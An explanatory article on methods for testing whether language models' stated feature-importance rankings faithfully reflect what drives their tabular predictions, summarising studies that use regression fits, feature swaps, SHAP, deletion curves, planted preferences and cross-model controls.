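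Suppose, using invented rates, that faithful explanations agree with the tree model 70% of the time and unfaithful ones 60% of the time. Unfaithful explanations might agree this often because general knowledge is usually enough to name the main features. Faithful ones might disagree 30% of the time because the language model and the tree model don't always rely on the same features. Agreement would then multiply the odds that an explanation is faithful by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and disagreement would multiply them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A researcher who thought there was a 50% chance that an explanation was faithful should raise it to 54% after agreement or lower it to 43% after disagreement.

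Agreement is stronger evidence when general knowledge would lead to the wrong answer. For a house where the tree model relies mainly on an unusual feature, unfaithful explanations might agree with the SHAP ranking only 20% of the time. If faithful ones still agreed 70% of the time, the ratio of the two rates would be 3.5, and agreement would raise the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 78%. But faithful explanations would agree that often only if the language model also relied on the unusual feature, so the calculation again depends on both models relying on the same feature.

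Ten independent cases of agreement would multiply the odds by 1.17 ten times, or by 4.7 in total. If the language model gives the same list for every house, the ten cases may provide little more evidence than one.

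## Testing faithfulness directly

To test faithfulness directly, researchers have to find out which features the language model's own predictions depend on. The method that takes the least computation is to analyse predictions the model has already made. Researchers can also alter the prompt dozens or hundreds of times per row, or train the model to have preferences they have chosen.

### Fitting a simple model to existing predictions

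If a language model has valued 1,000 houses, a researcher can train a simpler model to reproduce those valuations and see which features the simpler model uses. This requires no further calls to the language model.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested stated reasons this way. They asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models to choose between two options, such as two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. With each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 training problems:

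$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, and *d*<sub>*f*</sub> is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute *f*, from −2 to 2. The attribute's contribution to the choice is *β*<sub>*f*</sub>*d*<sub>*f*</sub>. The fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice.

On new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The models named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution 61.0% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would give 25%, or somewhat more if the model picked only among attributes that favoured its choice. Mismatches occurred in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. A match rate for the top feature is therefore hard to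 interpret without knowing how much larger its contribution was than the next.

Explanations can also overstate a feature's influence. In the credit decisions studied in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Claude's explanations gave an applicant's status as a foreign worker a "high" weight in 56.8% of cases. But the weights fitted to the decisions showed that the language models relied on this attribute less than the organisation they were meant to imitate did. Claude seems to have exaggerated its use of a protected attribute rather than hidden it.

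Freedman and Toni built their problems so that the attributes varied fairly independently of one another. When a table has near-duplicate columns, such as grade and sub-grade, a regression can't reliably show which of the two the language model used. To separate their effects, the researcher has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

### Swapping a feature group in the prompt

A researcher can measure how much a house's location affects its predicted price by swapping in the location of another house and running the language model again. The address, the coordinates and any other columns in the location group should all come from the same donor house. Repeating this with about five donors and averaging the absolute changes in the predicted price gives a score for location. Scoring every other group the same way produces a ranking of the groups by how much the model relies on them.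 With 13 groups and five donors, this takes 65 altered prompts per house.

The researcher also needs to measure the noise level, which is how much the predicted price changes after edits that shouldn't affect it, such as listing the features in a different order.

The examples in the prompt complicate the test. A prompt may contain five nearby houses and five similar ones, as in the study by Geerts and colleagues. When researchers swap a feature value, they can keep these ten examples fixed or let the code select them again for the altered house. Reselection replaces the five nearby examples when the location changes, and may replace the five similar ones when the floor area changes. If researchers reselect examples, they have to do so for every feature in the test, or the comparison will be biased toward location.

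Suppose the average changes in predicted price, in thousands of dollars, are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Group swapped | Examples fixed | Examples reselected |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 90 | 120 |
| Grade | 60 | 75 |
| Location | 28 | 130 |
| Bathrooms | 15 | 18 |
| Year built | 12 | 14 |
| Condition | 10 | 11 |
| Harmless edit | 8 | 8 |

With the examples fixed, location ranks third and is well above the noise, so a stated top five that left it out would be unfaithful. With the examples reselected, location ranks first, but most of its effect comes from example prices that the researcher's code put in the prompt. The fixed version is the fairer test of the model's list, since the list could contain only the names of the target's features. A buyer can use the reselected version to see what the whole valuation tool would do if the house were somewhere else.

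Keeping the same examples after a swap also causes a problem, because the five "nearby" houses are no longer nearby. A model that compares the addresses might give those houses less weight, while one that ignores the addresses might keep its estimate close to their prices. A second run without examples shows how much this affects the results.

Researchers can delete the location instead of swapping it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives two standard measures for deletion tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. A faithful top five should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near zero. For prices, the size of the change is more useful than the drop, because removing an undesirable feature can raise the predicted price.

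Deleting a feature can understate its importance. If the address is deleted but the five nearby sales remain, the language model may infer the neighbourhood from them and predict the same price. If the model gets no location at all, it may assume an average one, so its prediction may barely change for a house in an average area. Swapping in a different location avoids both problems, although the new location may not fit the rest of the row.

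Freedman and Toni tested both kinds of change on 314 cases in which the model had named one attribute and the regression had identified another. Deleting the attribute identified by the regression changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar figures, 59.6% and 30.6%. The regression was therefore better than the models' explanations at identifying which attributes affected their choices.

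The 36.0% may also be mostly noise. When Freedman and Toni varied only the prompt order and sampled repeatedly, two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time. That figure comes from a wider set of models and problems, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why swap test results need to be compared with a noise level.

The main weakness of swapping one group at a time is that it can understate the influence of redundant features. If a prompt contains both grade and sub-grade, changing only one may barely change the prediction, even though the model relies heavily on the information they share. The researcher can swap them together or use a method that changes many combinations of features.

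### SHAP values for the language model

SHAP does this systematically, but it is expensive for a language model. For *K* rows, *T* random orders of the features, *M* features and *B* background rows, AlMarri and colleagues give the approximate number of calls in their October 2025 study as

$$K \times T \times (M+1) \times B$$

For one loan with 21 features, four orders and five background rows, this gives 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. The real number may be closer to 840, because the paper also states that each order takes about 2*M* evaluations, as the software goes through the features forwards and then backwards. The paper estimates that Kernel SHAP would have needed about 2,205.

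The October study checked three models' statements about the direction of two features, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. All matched the SHAP values except Gemma-2-9B's statement about debt-to-income.

In December 2025, AlMarri and colleagues extended the check to 47 numerical features across three tasks: company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance workers' licences. Testing four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters took about 1.32 million calls by the first formula. The table shows how many stated directions matched the models' own SHAP values, first when the model gave only a direction and then when it also had to give a brief explanation.

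| | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12) | Licences (15) | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10, then 13 | 8, then 8 | 5, then 6 | 50.0%, then 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7, then 6 | 5, then 7 | 9, then 8 | 45.6%, then 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 7, then 4 | 3, then 7 | 4, then 5 | 28.9%, then 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3, then 6 | 4, then 3 | 4, then 5 | 25.0%, then 29.4% |

With three possible answers, the baseline is 33%. Across all four models, 69 of 188 answers (37%) matched without an explanation and 78 (41%) matched with one. Only Gemma was clearly above the baseline. The baseline may be too low, because a model that always answered "negative" would beat 33% if most of its SHAP directions were negative.

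These results are weaker evidence against self-explanation than they appear. The models gave each feature's direction from its name alone, without seeing a row or a prediction, so a model could answer correctly about finance and still contradict its own SHAP values if it predicted badly. On the licence task, two of the four models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, separated the two classes worse than random guessing would. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat such answers as descriptions of the model, but it doesn't show how well a model explains a prediction it has just made.

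The models were also all small, even by 2025 standards, so current models may describe themselves much better or worse.

LightGBM's ranking would have been a poor substitute for the models' own reliance rankings on these tasks, since the average correlation between the two was never above 0.15.

With only four orders and five background rows, the SHAP values themselves contain error. If the model ignores a feature, random errors push its SHAP values above zero for some rows and below zero for others. Mean absolute SHAP takes absolute values before averaging, so these errors don't cancel and the feature gets a positive score. The lower half of a ranking by this measure may be mostly noise.

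A researcher can measure the error in a reliance ranking by estimating the ranking twice, with different random orders and background rows. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.6, even a perfectly accurate stated ranking should correlate with either one at only about √0.6, or 0.77. A faithfulness score of 0.7 would then be close to the highest score expected.

### Deletion curves

A deletion curve tests a whole ranking instead of one feature. The researcher deletes the first feature in the ranking from the prompt, then the second as well, and so on, recording the model's confidence in its original answer each time. Confidence should fall faster when the ranking better reflects how much the model relies on each feature.

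*TabSHAP* applied this test to a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Adult income data and on a heart disease dataset. The method always deletes a complete field, such as "age:50", because deleting single tokens could turn an age of 50 into 0. To build its ranking, it first scores the prompt with different sets of fields present:

$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(P_{\text{full}}, P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

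*P*<sub>full</sub> denotes the class probabilities when every field is present, and *P*<sub>*S*</sub> denotes them when only the fields in *S* remain. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, ranging from 0 if they are identical to at most ln 2. If deleting a person's occupation reduces the probability of a high income from 90% to 50%, *v* falls from 1 to about 0.85. A field's importance is the average *v* of the sets of fields that contain it minus the average *v* of those that don't. This approximates a Shapley value and takes up to 800 calls per row.

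On the income data, XGBoost's SHAP ranking had a correlation of about 0.65 with TabSHAP's ranking for the language model. But deleting features in XGBoost's order lowered the language model's confidence less than deleting them in TabSHAP's order. A tree model's ranking can therefore correlate fairly well with a language model's reliance on features and still be a worse guide to its predictions than TabSHAP's ranking.

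The comparison favored TabSHAP, which had calculated its ranking by deleting fields from the same prompts, so it would have been surprising if XGBoost's ranking had done better. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is hard to judge because the paper presents only curves, without a summary score or an interval, and covers one model and two small tables.

The paper did not test a stated ranking, but a researcher can easily add one. Here are invented figures for a model's confidence that a loan will be repaid:

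| Features deleted | Measured order | Stated order | Tree order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 66% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 55% | 58% | 66% | 78% |

Averaged over the three deletions, confidence is 61.7% with the measured order, 69.3% with the stated order and 82.7% with a random one. Relative to the random order, the stated order therefore lowers confidence by about 63% as much as the measured order does. It also lowers confidence more than the tree order does, and that comparison is fair because neither order had the advantage that TabSHAP's measured order had. A fifth column with a ranking based on feature names alone would show whether the stated order contains anything beyond general knowledge.

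The first few deletions deserve the most weight. Once ten of the 13 fields are deleted, the prompt has so little information that the model may just use its general estimate of how often people repay. Replacing fields with another borrower's values, instead of deleting them, keeps the prompt complete.

### Planting known preferences

All of these tests rely on an estimate of what drives the predictions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained preferences into the model, so they could choose what would drive its decisions. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each choice involved five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100.

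Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker, or 5,000 in total. The training data included the two options and the preferred one, but not the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

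Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They compared the answers with the weights the models actually used, so that a model wouldn't be penalized for failing to learn a planted weight. The table shows the correlations for both models.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
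| After planting the weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the second row. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and a sensible guess about condo buyers would be right only by chance. The original models had the same general knowledge, and their answers barely correlated with the weights in use. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their past choices, because those were in other conversations.

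For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. They swapped the halves and averaged the results. The improvement suggests that models can learn to report more than they do by default. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%.

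The training also helped with decision-makers without planted weights, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to ordinary use, but without random weights, general knowledge about what people like could shape both the choices and the reports. The training may have taught the models to express that knowledge on a better scale.

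Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also teach it to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as a fact about the character. A second model with the same training might then report the first model's weights just as accurately. The study had two such models but did not compare one's reports with the other's choices.

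The method could be adapted to house prices. A researcher could generate prices from random weights, so that old houses might be worth more and location might not matter, then fine-tune a language model on them and ask it to rank the features by importance. If location didn't affect the generated prices but the model still ranked it first, it would be repeating common assumptions about house prices. This test requires access to fine-tuning, and the result applies only to the fine-tuned copy. It tests whether a model can report what it has learned, but can't confirm that its explanation of a particular valuation is right.

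### Comparing with another model's explanation

A stated ranking can match the model's reliance ranking because both reflect general knowledge. To check for this, the researcher can see whether the ranking fits the model's own reliance any better than a different model's ranking does. Suppose the correlations for two language models are as follows:

| | Reliance of A | Reliance of B |
|---|---|---|
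| Stated by A | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Stated by B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Nearly all of the match is generic, even though A's score of 0.62 looks respectable on its own. The average score is 0.595 for the two models' own rankings and 0.565 for the crossed pairs, so the self-advantage is only 0.03.

An explanation can be faithful even when the self-advantage is small. If both models rely mainly on floor area and both explanations name it, both explanations are correct and the advantage is zero. The control is most informative when the two models rely on different features, because then a generic answer can't be correct for both.

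In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed this control for predictions of behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as whether it would continue a sequence with an even number, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data about Llama didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

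They then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour and asked it about that behaviour again. Its answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had received no new training in describing itself.

The models could not, however, predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama's answers (74.5% versus 76.5%). More importantly for feature rankings, a model may be able to predict its answer without knowing the reasons for it. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models worked out their response internally and then read off the requested property. Doing so would not reveal which inputs had affected the response.

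Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, brought the control closer to tabular explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on tables about health, income and business. Each model made a yes-or-no prediction for one row and explained it. Five other language models then had to guess its answer for a similar row, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

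$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, the score is 8/25, or 32%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained useful information about the models' behaviour. A perfect score wasn't possible because the models sometimes gave inconsistent answers. For Qwen3-32B, this limited the score to 77.8%, and its actual score was 35.6%.

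Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The scores fell for all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models, for instance, scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Models' own explanations therefore helped slightly more, but between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

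Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five guessers to the wrong answer. In the income data, this happened more often when the second row differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect on the rate. These failures seem to come from the models' difficulty describing how they used the most relevant features, rather than from hiding a bias.

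Later results on self-advantage conflict:

- In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), from June, a model trained to explain itself did better than a second model trained to explain it. Its explanations also followed its current behaviour as that behaviour changed.
- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), from August, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect answers. Training made the models better at predicting their own answers, but each was equally good at predicting the other's after training on the same data.
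- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), from September, models' answers about themselves fitted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24), though averaging several answers also removes noise.

These studies covered different tasks, and only Mayne and colleagues used mainly tabular data. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the self-advantage in current models on tabular data is still uncertain.

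Some researchers also dispute what a self-advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may predict each other poorly even if neither introspects. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related criticism, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. Mayne and colleagues took their substitute explanations only from other model families, so their results can't rule this out. Taking them from a closely related model, such as another version of the same model, would be a harder test. But the dispute matters more for theories of introspection than for a house buyer, who needs an accurate explanation and has little reason to care how the model arrived at it.

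### Objections to altered prompts

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removing or masking parts of a prompt is an unreliable test for language models, partly because the model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. For example, language models sometimes predict the same sentiment for a review even after every emotional word is removed. Altered text can also look unnatural, and synthetic replacements may contain patterns that the model exploits.

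The first point is less of a problem for feature rankings. If a language model predicts the same price whatever the address is, the address doesn't drive its prediction, and a faithful ranking should put it near the bottom. The test gives the wrong answer only if the model infers the missing information from the rest of the prompt, which is a reason to swap features instead of deleting them.

The second point is more serious, since the price a model gives for a mansion at a trailer park's address may reveal little about how it values ordinary houses. Mayne and colleagues avoided such prompts by using only real rows. They grouped numbers into ranges so that close pairs would exist, then looked for pairs in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A researcher studying location could look for houses of nearly the same size, grade and age in different areas. The remaining small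 differences would add some noise, but every prompt would describe a house that exists. If real pairs and artificial swaps give similar rankings, the unnatural prompts probably had little effect on the results.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, meaning that a model's outputs fit together. Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns the reasoning process inside the model. A model might use one process to predict and another to explain, and the results could still agree. Self-consistency would then be necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several published tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results, which is hard to explain if all of them measure faithfulness.

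Their alternative, CC-SHAP, doesn't require edited inputs. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each input token contributes to the model's answer and how much it contributes to the words of the explanation. If the two patterns are similar, the model used the same inputs for both. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a small step towards measuring faithfulness, but still class it as a measure of self-consistency.

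CC-SHAP can miss the most important error in a feature ranking. Suppose a model relies on the address to set a price, then reads the address again and writes that location played no part. The address contributes to both outputs, so the two patterns of contributions could match closely even though the explanation is false. A swap test would catch this because it compares the content of the explanation with how the price changes.

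The objection is correct about reasoning processes, but a stated ranking is only a claim that some inputs affected the prediction more than others, and changing the inputs tests that claim directly. Limited coverage is a harder problem, because a model can pass the test on the houses included and rely on different features for a kind of house that was left out.
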